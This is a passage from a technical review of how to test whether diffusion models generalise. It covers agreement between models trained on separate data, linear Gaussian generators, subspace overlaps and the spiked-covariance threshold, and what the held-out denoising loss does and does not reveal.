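The denoising errors followed the same pattern. Networks trained on few images denoised those images well and new images badly. With 100,000 training images, the errors on training and new images matched at every noise level. As the subsets grew, the cosine similarity between the two models' outputs rose towards 1 and became higher than the similarity between each output and its closest training image, which fell.

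The result also held for photographs of bedrooms and for a smaller network with a different design. Networks that were each trained on 100 bedroom photographs combined pieces of several training images, a form of copying that a search for whole duplicates could miss. Larger images needed more training data, but the amount needed grew more slowly than image size.

The case for generalisation rests on the quality of the samples as well as their agreement. Without any assumptions, the number of examples needed to estimate a density grows exponentially with the dimension. Two networks that agree after training on 100,000 photographs must therefore have strong built-in preferences for some images over others, which come from the architecture and the optimiser. If those preferences suited photographs badly, the networks would agree on bad pictures. Because the pictures are good, Kadkhodaie and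 colleagues conclude that the preferences match the distribution of photographs well.

They supported this with artificial images for which theory gives the best possible denoising performance. For images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, the networks' error fell at close to the best possible rate as the noise decreased.

Two other experiments gave less favourable results. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a denoiser on 100,000 images of a disk that varied in position, size and brightness. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep only the five directions in which such an image can change. The network also kept some oscillating patterns, so its error was higher than the ideal denoiser's. In the other experiment, they scrambled the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same permutation for every face. An ideal denoiser would do just as well on these images, since it could unscramble,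 denoise and scramble again, but the network did much worse than on ordinary faces.

These are errors of bias. They come from the network's inductive biases, which a second network of the same design would share, so comparing the two would probably not reveal them. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation in a way that is "agnostic to model bias", so a model can meet their definition despite such errors.

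The agreement on faces was also imperfect. From one starting noise, the models trained on 100,000 images produced different faces, and their paths separated about halfway through sampling. In Example A, a starting noise close to the line that divides the two clouds can end in either cloud, because even two excellent models place that line slightly differently. With 100,000 training examples each, their shares of one cloud differ by about 0.2 percentage points by chance, so they send about 0.2% of starting noises to opposite clouds.

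### Agreement across architectures

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested how much agreement depends on the choice of model. They compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, which differed in architecture (convolutional networks and transformers), training loss, noise schedule and sampler. They gave each pair of models the same 10,000 starting noises and counted two outputs as a match if their similarity, measured with a network built to detect copied images, was above 0.6. Even for the least similar pair, about 70% of the outputs matched.

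All seven models had the same training data, unlike the models in the test above. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues varied the size of the training set, agreement was high with few images because the models all copied the same ones. Agreement was lower at intermediate sizes and high again with many images, when the models produced new ones. Agreement between models trained on the same data can therefore be a sign of copying, which is why the procedure uses separate halves.

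Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that when the models filled in missing parts of a picture, convolutional networks still agreed with one another, but much less with transformers. They suggest that this task gives the networks noisy inputs unlike those used in training. Agreement in ordinary sampling may therefore hold only for the inputs that arise in ordinary sampling.

Many researchers take agreement between models' samples as evidence that diffusion models learn one particular way of generalising. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), for example, cites agreement across architectures and separate training subsets as a sign that the models share a consistent map from noise to images. The evidence supports this, but two models can share a map that produces the wrong distribution.

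### What two random halves have in common

To find the source of the agreement, Wang and colleagues split FFHQ, another collection of face photographs, into two sets of 30,000 images at 32 by 32 pixels. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each set, then sampled all four models from the same noise with a deterministic sampler. The outputs were similar across both sets and both architectures, and closer to one another than to the nearest training images.

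They then replaced the networks with the simplest possible denoiser, one whose output is a linear function of its input. Trained on data with mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂, and started from high noise, it gives the sample

x = μ̂ + Σ̂^(1/2) z

where z is the starting noise scaled to unit variance. This generator stretches the noise along the data's main directions of variance and adds the average image. It learns nothing from the data beyond the mean and the covariance, so its samples are always Gaussian.

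The linear generators from the two halves produced nearly identical images, because two random sets of 30,000 photographs have almost the same mean and covariance. These images also looked much like the networks' outputs from the same noise, although at 64 by 64 pixels they were visibly worse, especially around edges. The networks' samples were more similar across the two halves when they were closer to the linear prediction, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between samples. Wang and colleagues report that trained networks disagree far more than the linear theory predicts. The mean and covariance seem to explain why the models produce roughly the same face, but they explain much less about where the models differ.

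To test whether agreement requires matching means and covariances, Wang and colleagues chose training sets that differed. They ordered the photographs by position along the second leading direction of the data and took a set of 3,000 from each of the bottom, middle and top. A fourth set mixed photographs from both extremes. Networks trained on these sets agreed clearly less than networks trained on random sets of the same size, and those trained on the top and bottom sets agreed least. The result held for both architectures, and for convolutional networks trained on 10,000 images per set.

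The experiment shows that a careless split, such as older photographs in one half and newer ones in the other, can make two good models look inconsistent. It does not show that equal means and covariances are enough for agreement, because the top and bottom photographs differ in other ways too. The linear generator is better evidence for that, since it uses only the mean and covariance and agrees almost perfectly with the linear generator trained on the other half. It can also have a large error that the test cannot detect.

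### A Gaussian fitted to two clouds

Suppose an evaluator takes data from Example A with equal weights, splits it in half, and trains a linear denoiser on each half. Each model then samples from a Gaussian with mean close to zero and variance close to 26 along u, as in Example B with β = 25.

The two models agree more closely as the data grow. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine similarity of their outputs from the same noise is about 0.73 with 1,000 examples in each half, 0.975 with 10,000 and 0.998 with 100,000, by a formula that the next section explains. But both models remain wrong about u. Their standard deviation along u is √26 ≈ 5.1, so about 38% of their samples fall within 2.5 (0.49 standard deviations) of the midpoint. The true distribution has 0.6% of its probability in that region, which begins 2.5 standard deviations from the centre of each cloud. More data cannot reduce the 38%,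 because the best linear denoiser gives this Gaussian even with infinite data.

Comparing the samples with the training images does not reveal the error either. A sample at the midpoint between the clouds is typically about 45.0 from a training point, only 0.3 further than a correct sample is from the points in its own cloud. This difference is well within chance variation.

If the cloud at −5u has only 1% of the weight, the same two models miss that mode altogether. The fitted Gaussian has mean 4.9 and variance 1.99 along u, and it gives the region within 2.5 of the rare cloud's centre a probability of less than one in ten million. Each model misses the cloud even though its 100,000 training examples include about 1,000 from it, and the two models still agree almost perfectly.

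A U-Net or a transformer would probably separate two such clouds easily. The linear model matters because it scores higher on the test than any real network in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A high score therefore doesn't rule out that the networks also miss something the linear model misses.

Cosine similarity can also be high when two samples are in different modes. Suppose that two models give the same output except that one puts it in the cloud at +5u and the other in the cloud at −5u. The two outputs have squared lengths of about 1,025 and an inner product of about 975, so their cosine similarity is about 0.95. Kadkhodaie and colleagues treated two photographs as duplicates above that level. An evaluator who has some idea of what the modes are should check whether paired outputs fall in the same mode, as well as how similar they are.

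### Two models that lack the same modes

The linear models fail because they cannot represent two clouds. Flexible models can also agree on an incomplete distribution if, as Maillard and Goldt point out, both capture the same subset of modes. If both models learn only the cloud at +5u, and learn it well, their samples match and do not closely resemble any training image, but half of the distribution is missing.

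Two separately trained models would probably lose the same mode if the cause is the model's design or the way training proceeds. A generator that is too smooth, for example, is equally smooth in both copies. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) argues that flow models, under their usual training objective, learn the modes of the data one after another, with each taking longer than the last. If so, two flow models trained for the same time on separate halves would tend to stop with the same late modes missing. Faults in the original collection also carry over to both halves. If the data set has no faces in profile, neither half will have any, and a filter that removes near-duplicates before the split can thin out a mode whose members all look alike.

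When modes are missing by chance, the two halves can miss different ones. Suppose the rare cloud in Example A has weight 0.001 and each half contains 1,000 examples. Both halves lack the cloud with probability 0.14, and exactly one lacks it with probability 0.47. In the second case the models should disagree, but only for very few noise inputs. A model that learns the cloud from one or two examples produces it about 10 to 20 times in 10,000 samples, which barely changes the average similarity, so it is worth inspecting the worst-matching pairs individually.

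### Comparing a model with a known truth

When P* is known, the same idea measures the error directly. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Models via Probability Flow Distance*, start a model and the true distribution from the same noise and compare where they end. For two distributions p and q, the probability flow distance is

PFD(p, q) = ( E‖Ψ(Φ_p(z)) − Ψ(Φ_q(z))‖² )^(1/2)

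Here Φ_p(z) is the output of the deterministic sampler from noise z with the exact scores of p, and the average is over z. Ψ is a fixed network that turns an image into features closer to human perception, and theoretical work can leave it out. Without Ψ, the distance is zero only when p and q are the same distribution, so if two models agree on the wrong distribution, neither has zero distance from the true one.

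For Example A, one can work out both maps by hand. The sampler treats each direction separately. Along u, the true map sends the lower half of the noise values to the cloud at −5 and the upper half to the cloud at +5, keeping their order. It sends a noise value of 0.2 to about 4.0, but the fitted Gaussian sends it to 1.0, in the gap between the clouds. The true map sends 1.41 to about 6.0, and the Gaussian sends it to 7.2. Averaged over all noise values, this error along u gives a distance of 2.3, which remains however much data the linear model has. The finite training sample adds further error, which shrinks as n grows.

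| Training examples in each half | Distance between the two models | Distance from each model to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

As the sample size grows, the distance between the models falls towards zero, but their distance to the true distribution levels off at 2.3. With small samples, the models are further from each other than from the true distribution, because their random errors add up.

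The true distribution of photographs is unknown, so Zhang, Huang and colleagues use the distribution of a trained diffusion model, the "teacher", as P*. They train a "student" on samples from the teacher and compare what the two models generate from the same 10,000 noise inputs. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the students had between 0.9 and 55.7 million parameters and trained on 64 to 65,536 samples. The distance to the teacher fell steadily as students moved from copying to generalising, while common measures such as the held-out loss did not follow the change consistently. When the change happened depended on the number of samples divided by the square root of the number of parameters, so a network four times as large needs about twice as much data to generalise.

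When the truth is known, error can also be split into bias and variance, which is not possible with two models alone. Zhang, Huang and colleagues do this by comparing the outputs of many student models from the same noise, using the teacher's output as the truth. With 65,536 samples, larger students had less bias and more variance, and medium-sized ones had the lowest total error.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues prove that a finite number of noises is enough to estimate the distance, but their bound contains a factor exp(LT²/2), where L is the steepest slope of the score and T is a noise level. In Example A, the slope reaches 24 between the clouds, so even with T = 1 the factor is about 160,000, and the required number of noises grows as its fourth power. In practice, 10,000 noises were enough for CIFAR-10, but the proof does not guarantee that so few are enough for data with well-separated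 modes.

The choice of teacher matters more, because if the teacher lacks faces in profile, a student that also lacks them scores perfectly. The teacher and the students were all U-Nets, so the target was a distribution that a U-Net can produce, and the bias measured against real photographs may be larger. In an earlier version of this test, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained a second model on samples from a first, and 80% of the paired outputs matched. They also used an artificial mixture of Gaussians with a known score, and the model's score error shrank as the data grew. Every component was centred at the origin, so the experiment did not test whether a model keeps separate modes.

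An evaluator who looks only at the average can miss a rare mode even when the truth is known exactly. When the cloud at −5u has 1% of the weight, the fitted Gaussian drops it, yet its distance to the truth with unlimited data is only about 0.7. That is less than half the ordinary sampling error with 100,000 training examples, which is about 1.6. A better test is to use the true map to find the noises that should lead to the rare cloud, about 100 in every 10,000, and check where the model sends them. The fitted Gaussian sends none of them to that cloud.

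## When the models agree but the main latent factor is not recovered: an exactly solved Gaussian case

The linear denoisers fitted to Example A agree on a wrong distribution, and more data do not remove the error, because a Gaussian cannot have two humps. In Example B the data are Gaussian, so a Gaussian model approaches the truth as the sample grows. Maillard and Goldt calculated how fast this happens and found that two models can agree almost perfectly on their samples before either recovers the direction u in which the data vary most.

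### One Gaussian model and three overlaps

Their training set has n draws x₁, …, xₙ from Example B, whose covariance is I + βuuᵀ. The model is the linear generator of the previous section, with the mean fixed at zero and a term σ²I added to the sample covariance. It turns the noise z into a sample x̃:

Σ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ + σ²I

x̃ = Σ̂^(1/2) z

The term σ²I adds the same small variance in every direction, so the model keeps some variance even in directions where the training set has none. A linear diffusion sampler that stops when the remaining noise has standard deviation σ generates the same distribution, which follows from a formula in Wang and colleagues' paper. The numbers below use σ = 0.

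Maillard and Goldt define three overlaps, each between 0 and 1:

- The memorisation overlap m is the absolute cosine similarity between a generated sample and the most similar training example, averaged over the noise z.
- The convergence overlap q is the absolute cosine similarity between the outputs of two models, trained on separate data, from the same noise, averaged over that noise.
- The subspace overlap Q is the absolute inner product between the leading eigenvectors of the two models' covariances. It needs no matching noise, so an evaluator could also compute it for two GANs.

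The table gives their values in 1,000 dimensions. The columns for q and Q use Maillard and Goldt's formulas for large d, and the column for m adds a correction for finite d.

| Training examples per model | m | q | Q at β = 0.3 | Q at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.975 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 0.998 | 0.86 | 0.997 |

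With β = 0.3 and 10,000 examples, the models' leading directions have nothing in common, even though a reader who looked only at m and q would conclude that the models have stopped copying and almost finished learning.

### Copying ends after a few examples

With one training example, the model can only return that example multiplied by a random number, so m = 1. (The absolute value means that a photographic negative also counts as a copy.) With a few examples in a high dimension, the examples are nearly at right angles to each other, and each output is a mixture of them with independent Gaussian weights z₁, …, zₙ. The overlap is then

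m ≈ E[ maxᵢ |zᵢ| / √(z₁² + … + zₙ²) ]

This gives 0.90 for two examples and 0.61 for ten, and it falls roughly as √(2 log n / n) for large n. The formula does not depend on the dimension d, so copying fades after the same small number of examples whether d is a thousand or a million.

In the table, m levels off at about 0.14 rather than zero because even a random vector unrelated to the training set would have a best match of 0.14 among 100,000 training examples in 1,000 dimensions.

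A model with a low m can still depend on its training set. When n is below d, every output is a weighted sum of the training examples, so the model has no variance outside their span. At n = 100, m is only 0.29, but the model is still far from the true distribution.

Neural networks can copy much larger training sets than a linear model can, and they may copy in some regions but not others. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, replace the trained network with a kernel density estimate, which puts a small blob of probability around each training example. The estimate near a point x depends on p_in(x), the probability that a new draw from P* lands within a blob's radius of x. If n × p_in(x) is well below one, x probably has no training example nearby, and the estimate there consists of isolated peaks on single examples. If it is well above one,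 the blobs overlap and the estimate is smooth. The chance that none of the n examples falls near x is (1 − p_in)ⁿ, which has the same form as the chance that a training set misses a mode. The transition between the two regimes becomes sharp in high dimensions.

Merger and Goldt also trained U-Nets on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured how isolated each training image was by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. The networks copied isolated images most. As the number of training images grew, copying faded in dense regions before sparse ones, and classes with more varied images were copied more than uniform classes. So the average m can be low while the model still copies its rare training images.

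### Agreement depends on the bulk

The formula for q follows in four steps.

1. In high dimensions the length of x̃ hardly varies from one noise to the next, and the average variance per direction is close to 1. The average cosine similarity is therefore close to the trace of Σ̂₀^(1/2) Σ̂₁^(1/2) divided by d, where Σ̂₀ and Σ̂₁ are the two models' covariances.
2. Expand both matrices in their eigenvectors. The trace becomes a sum over all pairs, one eigenvector from each model, of √λᵢ √λ′ⱼ times the squared inner product of the two eigenvectors.
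3. Apart from the spike, the data look the same in every direction, so the eigenvectors of one model point randomly with respect to those of the other. Each squared inner product averages 1/d.
4. The double sum then splits into a product of two equal averages:

q = (average of √λ)²

Since the eigenvalues average 1, q also equals 1 minus the variance of √λ. If every learnt variance were 1, as in the true bulk, q would be 1.

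With finite data, the learnt variances spread out even when all the true ones are equal. They follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which runs from (1 − 1/√γ)² to (1 + 1/√γ)² when γ is above 1. At γ = 1 the learnt variances lie between 0 and 4, and q = 0.72. At γ = 10 they lie between 0.47 and 1.73, and q ≈ 0.975. For larger γ, q is close to 1 − 1/(4γ), and for small γ it is close to γ. The models therefore go gradually from no agreement to near-perfect agreement while n is comparable to d.

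The strength β does not appear in the formula because the spike changes only one of the d eigenvalues. At β = 0.3 and d = 1,000, the direction u has 0.13% of the total variance. Even at β = 25 it has 2.5%, which at γ = 1 raises q from 0.720 to 0.728. With this small correction, the formula gives the similarities of 0.73, 0.975 and 0.998 quoted earlier for the linear models fitted to two clouds.

The argument assumes that β stays fixed as d grows. If one direction held half the total variance, finding it would be enough to give two models a high q. Maillard and Goldt also bound the KL divergence per dimension from above and below in terms of q, so a small KL divergence per dimension, like a high q, does not show that the models have recovered the main latent factor.

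### Recovery has a threshold

The leading eigenvector of each model's covariance is partly aligned with u and partly a random direction at right angles to it. The random parts of two separate models have almost no overlap, so Q is the square of one model's overlap with u. For large d,

Q = (β²γ − 1) / (β(1 + βγ)) when γ > 1/β²

and Q = 0 at smaller loads. Probability theorists call the abrupt change the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

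The threshold comes from a competition between the spike and the noise. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) gives a simple heuristic: the leading direction stops pointing towards u when the largest learnt variance is no bigger than what noise produces by itself. The exact values agree. Above the threshold, according to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), the largest learnt variance tends to

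(1 + β)(1 + 1/(βγ))

This is larger than the true 1 + β because the leading eigenvector also picks up directions in which the sample, by chance, varies more than the true distribution. Below the threshold, as *Sparse PCA* (2024) explains, the largest learnt variance is at the upper edge of the bulk, (1 + 1/√γ)², and the leading eigenvector is almost at right angles to u. The two expressions are equal at γ = 1/β². For β = 0.3, they both equal 1.69 at γ ≈ 11.1.

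At β = 0.3 and γ = 10, the load is just below the threshold, and the two models have q ≈ 0.975 and Q = 0. In 1,000 dimensions, q passes 0.9 at about 2,600 examples, whereas Q starts to rise at about 11,100 and passes 0.9 at about 141,000. An evaluator who stopped collecting data once the samples agreed would have far too few examples to recover the latent factor.

The order reverses for a strong spike. At β = 4 the threshold is γ = 1/16, or about 63 examples in 1,000 dimensions. At γ = 1, q is 0.72 and Q is 0.75, so each model's leading direction is 30 degrees from u. At β = 25, Q passes 0.9 at about 380 examples, when q is still below 0.4. Neither overlap can therefore be used as a measure of the other. The threshold is at n = d when β = 1, at larger n for weaker spikes and at smaller n for stronger ones.

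*Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* points out that, for finite n and d, the probability of losing u grows without the sharp transition that the formula suggests. Two models trained near the threshold can therefore give quite different values of Q from one split of the data to the next, so an evaluator should repeat the measurement over several splits.

### The variance along u is still there

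Maillard and Goldt describe a model with high q and low Q as one that fits the bulk while missing the main latent factors. In this Gaussian model, however, the main factor is present in the samples at nearly the right strength.

The learnt variance along u is uᵀΣ̂u. Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018), in *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, use the fact that this quantity equals (1 + β) times an average of n squared standard Gaussians, so it concentrates around 1 + β as n grows, regardless of the threshold. At β = 0.3 with 10,000 examples, the learnt variance along u is 1.30, give or take 0.02, so the model's samples projected onto u have almost exactly the right distribution.

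The model fails to single out u because it gives other directions more variance. At γ = 10 the largest learnt variance is about 1.73, and by the Marchenko–Pastur law about 200 of the 1,000 eigenvectors have learnt variances above 1.3. In nearly all of these directions the true variance is about 1. A researcher who ranked the model's directions by variance to find what drives the data would find about 200 at the top of the list that rank highly because of chance variation in the training sample.

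A linear denoiser shows the same thing. Wang and colleagues prove that, when n and d are both large, training on finite data has the same average effect as raising the noise variance from σ² to a larger value κ. When nearly all the true variances equal 1, κ solves

κ = σ² + κ / (γ(1 + κ))

With σ² = 1 and γ = 10, κ ≈ 1.05. The average denoiser then multiplies the coordinate along u by 1.3/(1.3 + 1.05) ≈ 0.55 and the coordinate along a typical other direction by 1/(1 + 1.05) ≈ 0.49. With unlimited data, the factors would be 0.57 and 0.50. So at this load, where Q is zero, the average denoiser still shrinks the coordinate along u less than the others, and by nearly the right amount.

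An evaluator who knows u can detect the factor by measuring the variance along it, which is 1.30, compared with 1.00 ± 0.014 for data without a spike. Without knowing u, the evaluator cannot reliably tell from the sample that a spike exists. Perry and colleagues cite a proof by Onatski, Moreira and Hallin that, below the threshold and without prior knowledge of the direction, no statistical test for a spike has an error rate that tends to zero.

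The sum of all the learnt variances still gives weak evidence of the spike. It averages 1,000.3 with the spike and 1,000 without it, but varies by about 0.45 by chance. A test on this sum would do somewhat better than guessing.

Knowing something about the form of u does not always help. Perry and colleagues prove that the threshold stays the same if every coordinate of u has the same size and only the signs are unknown. But if u is sparse enough, a search through all possible spikes can detect one below the threshold. At β = 0.3 and γ = 10, their condition implies that this search succeeds when only about 3% of the coordinates are non-zero and these are equal in size. In 1,000 dimensions, that means 30 non-zero coordinates and roughly 10⁶⁶ candidate directions, too many to search.

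In Example B, then, Q = 0 is evidence about the amount of data as much as about the model. The linear model has learnt everything the sample covariance contains, and another method could find u only if it had suitable built-in assumptions. To interpret a low Q in practice, it helps to compute Q on the two halves of the training data as well as on the two models' samples. If both values are near zero, there may be too little data to show the factor. If the data halves agree on a leading direction and the models do not, the models have lost something that was in their data.

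Maillard and Goldt argue that a model of this kind may work well as a sampler and still mislead anyone who treats it as a scientific model. They slightly overstate how well it may work as a sampler, because it also produces too much variation in many directions, by as much as 73% in the worst one. The max-sliced distance, which they relate to Q by a formula, measures errors of this type.

### An unrecovered direction and a missing mode

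In Example B below the threshold, the learnt distribution covers every region that is common under P*. A missing mode is a much cruder error. If a model of Example A with equal weights drops the cloud at −5u, it loses half of the true distribution, the variance along u falls from 26 to 1, and the mean moves by 5. Someone who knows u would see the loss at once by projecting the samples onto u, but would see nothing wrong in the same projection for Example B.

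Two equally common clouds at ±a along u form separate humps only when a is above 1. Their extra variance a² is then also above 1, so the threshold for recovering u lies below n = d. For Example A, with a = 5, the formula gives a threshold of one or two training examples, and in practice a few dozen are enough to roughly align the leading direction with the line between the clouds. A balanced pair of well-separated modes therefore never remains unrecovered while q approaches 1.

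Rare modes are different because they add little variance. If the cloud at −5u has weight 0.001, the extra variance along u is only 0.1, and the threshold rises to about 100,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions. A training set of that size contains about 100 examples of the rare cloud. With fewer examples, a comparison of leading directions would not reveal the line between the clouds.

Q can also be close to 1 when the modes are wrong. The two linear models fitted to Example A, with 1,000 examples each, have Q ≈ 0.96 because they find u easily, but they put about 38% of their samples near the midpoint between the clouds. The leading eigenvector gives the direction along which the modes lie, but not the shape of the distribution along it.

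Q can detect one loss that q cannot. If two flexible models both learn only the cloud at +5u, q is high. But that cloud is round and has no leading direction, so Q computed from many samples falls to nearly zero, while Q computed from the two halves of the training data is still almost 1. Q falls because losing the other mode removed the largest source of variance in the data. If an unrelated factor had varied more, both models would have kept it as their leading direction and Q would have stayed high.

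### Why the leading direction of photographs is easy to find

In Example B, all directions but one have equal variance, whereas the variances in photographs fall steadily. Maillard and Goldt measured the covariance of greyscale CelebA faces and of small random patches of ImageNet photographs. The eigenvalues of both roughly follow a power law, in which the k-th largest shrinks as a fixed power of k. The largest belong to coarse patterns, such as one side of the picture being brighter than the other, and the smallest to fine detail.

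When they fitted the linear model to separate subsets of CelebA, Q was already large with a small number of images and then rose smoothly, with no threshold. The same happened with ImageNet. The models agreed on the coarse patterns, whose variance is so large that a few images are enough to learn them.

To separate this effect from latent structure, they built a model with both. It describes an image by its coordinates in a fixed basis, which for photographs is the Fourier basis, where each coordinate gives the strength and position of a wave pattern of a particular fineness. The coordinates have standard deviations

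σ_k ∝ k^(−α)

and the correlations between them are I + βuuᵀ. Here u describes which wave patterns rise and fall together because of a shared cause, and the σ_k describe how strong each pattern is. The full covariance multiplies the two:

Σ = Fᵀ D (I + βuuᵀ) D F

where D is the diagonal matrix of the σ_k and F changes the basis. The leading eigenvector of Σ is no longer u. In the Fourier basis, its i-th coordinate is proportional to

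σᵢuᵢ / (λ − σᵢ²)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue. A pattern with a large σᵢ gets a large coordinate, both from the numerator and because its σᵢ² is close to λ.

For example, with 1,000 patterns, α = 1, β = 1 and all the coordinates of u equal in size, the coarsest pattern has about 61% of the total variance and the next has 15%. By the formula, the leading eigenvector is almost purely the coarsest pattern, and its overlap with u is about 0.03. Standard error formulas for eigenvectors imply that two training sets of only 20 images each would give Q ≈ 0.95. Q would be practically the same with β = 0, when there is no latent factor to find, so a high Q in this case is not evidence of recovery.

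In this model, q also measures something different, because cosine similarity weights each direction by its variance and one direction holds most of the variance. Maillard and Goldt proved for Example B that q is insensitive to the leading direction, but their proof needs every direction to have a negligible share of the variance, so the result does not carry over unchanged to such data. Two models could have a high q because they agree on the coarse layout of the picture, and still differ in everything else.

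The differences between models trained on separate photographs follow the same hierarchy. Wang and colleagues show that at each noise level, two linear denoisers differ most along directions whose variance is close to κ, the effective noise variance. In denoisers trained on two halves of a face dataset, the differences looked like the broad outline of a face at high noise and like fine highlights at low noise. Finite data also make the denoisers shrink low-variance directions too much, which pulls fine detail towards the average image. Learning fine detail therefore takes more images than learning the outline.

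### The rotated overlap and its transition on real images

Maillard and Goldt remove the power law before they look for the latent factor. Their rotated subspace overlap Q* takes the following steps.

1. Take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of every image in each of two separate sets.
2. Subtract the average of each Fourier coefficient over the set and divide by its standard deviation, so that coarse and fine patterns have equal variance.
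3. Compute the correlation matrix of the coefficients in each set and find its leading eigenvector.
4. Take the absolute inner product of the two eigenvectors.

Step 2 divides out the σ_k, which leaves I + βuuᵀ, so the theory of Example B applies again. In simulations of the power-law model with β = 1, Q* rose sharply near the predicted threshold, γ = 1/β² = 1, while Q was already high at much smaller γ.

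Standardising the pixels instead of the Fourier coefficients would not help. All pixels have similar variances, so their correlation and covariance matrices have almost the same leading direction. Q* therefore depends on the basis, and an evaluator needs one in which the power law shows up as unequal variances. The Fourier basis works for photographs, but other data may need a different one.

Maillard and Goldt give social networks as an example. Communities appear as a few strong directions in the matrix of connections, but a few people with very many connections can dominate the leading direction. Two models can then agree on who is popular and still fail to recover the communities. Anyone evaluating network models would first have to remove the effect of popularity.

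As the theory predicts, Q* rose in a sharp transition on both CelebA and ImageNet as the number of images grew. The assumption of a spike is reasonable for these photographs, because a few eigenvalues of their correlation matrices in the Fourier basis stood clearly above the bulk. However, the thresholds of Example B do not predict how many photographs the transition takes. Maillard and Goldt measure the load on real images as n divided by the width w of the picture in pixels, whereas the theory uses γ = n/d. For pictures 64 pixels wide, a load of 1 means 64 images on their scale and 4,096 on the theory's.

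They ran a control to check that Q* responds to correlations rather than to the spectrum. Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude, which gives the strength of a wave pattern, and a phase, which gives its position. They shifted the phase of every coefficient in every CelebA image by an independent random amount. This keeps the power law exactly but destroys the correlations between patterns, including those that make the picture a face. Q* stayed close to zero however many images they used, while q and Q did not change. The power-law model with β = 0 gave the same result.

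The control also shows a limitation of q. Two linear models trained on faces agree with each other as well as two trained on phase-scrambled noise do, so their agreement does not show whether they have learnt anything specific to faces.

Maillard and Goldt then tested real diffusion models. They trained U-Nets on separate subsets of CelebA of increasing size, with four runs per size, each lasting about 200,000 steps with batches of 512 images. As the subsets grew, the models went from copying their training images to agreeing with each other. On the models' samples, Q was uninformative for the reason given above, and Q* again rose in a sharp transition. The transition also appeared in samples from the 2024 two-model experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, which used a different sampler and a denoiser that receives no information about the noise level, so it does not depend on one training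 recipe.

Two U-Nets can share an error, so Q* can be high even if both have found the wrong factor. In the Gaussian case, the models' errors are independent, so two models can agree on a leading direction only if both are close to u. Comparing the leading direction of each U-Net's samples with that of held-out photographs would detect a shared error, and needs only a fresh sample from P*. Q* also covers only the first direction. If two factors are equally strong, each model may mix them differently, and the inner product of the models' leading eigenvectors can be low although both have found the same pair. Comparing the planes spanned by each model's two leading directions would avoid this.

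### Factors that the covariance does not show

Maillard and Goldt note that their model estimates the covariance in one step, so it does not describe how a network's overlaps change during training or sampling. They also point out that a network's built-in biases may help it fit the bulk without helping it recover the latent factors. For example, a bias toward smooth, local patterns might speed up agreement between models. They think perhaps the most important open question is how to extend the comparison to models that generate text one word at a time.

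The Gaussian assumption is the most serious limit for studying modes, because separate modes are a non-Gaussian feature. A latent factor can leave the covariance unchanged and show up only in higher-order statistics, for instance when the data have the same variance along v as along every other direction but fall into two groups along v. Maillard and Goldt expect a wider gap between agreement and recovery in such cases. They cite a result that independent component analysis, a standard method for finding non-Gaussian directions, needs at least on the order of d² samples in high dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions that is about a million samples, whereas q for Gaussian data is already 0.975 at 10,000.

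*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) studies a denoiser trained by a form of stochastic gradient descent on d-dimensional data with one spike u in the covariance and another spike v that appears only in higher-order statistics. The denoiser finds u from a number of samples that grows only slightly faster than d. If the latent factors behind u and v are uncorrelated, it needs at least on the order of d³ samples to find v, or about a billion for d = 1,000. If they are positively correlated, the near-linear number is enough for v as well, because learning u helps the denoiser find v.

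So the number of samples needed to learn a non-Gaussian factor depends on whether it is correlated with something already visible in the covariance. In Example A, the line between the clouds is the leading direction of the covariance, so a network can find it early. If the two clouds were squeezed along u until their total variance in that direction was 1, the covariance would be the identity matrix, and q, Q and the learnt variance along u would be the same as for a single round Gaussian cloud.

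## Reading the held-out loss of a diffusion model

During training, developers of diffusion models mostly monitor the held-out loss, the denoiser's average squared error on examples outside the training set. This loss reflects structure that q and Q miss because they are computed from linear models. A network that has learnt that the data fall into two clouds denoises better than one that has not, even if the clouds are not visible in the covariance. The score-error bound from the first section also links a low loss to a small forward KL. But the bound depends on a sum over all noise levels, and a large error in the mode weights adds very little to that sum.

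### Why a low loss limits the distance to the truth

At a single noise level σ, the held-out loss of a denoiser f splits into two parts:

E‖f(y) − x‖² = E‖f(y) − f*(y)‖² + E‖f*(y) − x‖²

Here f*(y) = E[x | y] is the best possible denoiser. The last term is the floor, the uncertainty about the clean example that remains even for a perfect model. The other term, the excess error, depends on the network. By Tweedie's formula, dividing it by σ⁴ gives the squared error of the learnt score.

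Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, proved this bound. With noise levels up to σ_max instead of infinity, it has an extra term:

KL(P*‖P̂) ≤ ∫₀^σ_max E‖s*(y) − s(y)‖² σ dσ + KL(p_σmax‖p_start)

Here s* is the true score and s is the learnt one. The factor σ weights each noise level. The last term is the mismatch between the noisiest data and the pure noise the sampler starts from. For Example A with σ_max = 80, it is only about 0.00001 nats.

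The proof compares whole sampling paths. A sampler with the true scores and one with the learnt scores add the same kind of random noise at every step and differ only in how they push the sample. The KL divergence between the two sets of paths is the accumulated squared difference in the push, plus the divergence between the starting distributions. The end points are only part of the paths, so the divergence between them cannot be larger than the divergence between the paths. Song and colleagues also showed that the inequality becomes an equality if the sampler starts from the right noise and the learnt scores are exactly the scores of some distribution at every noise level.

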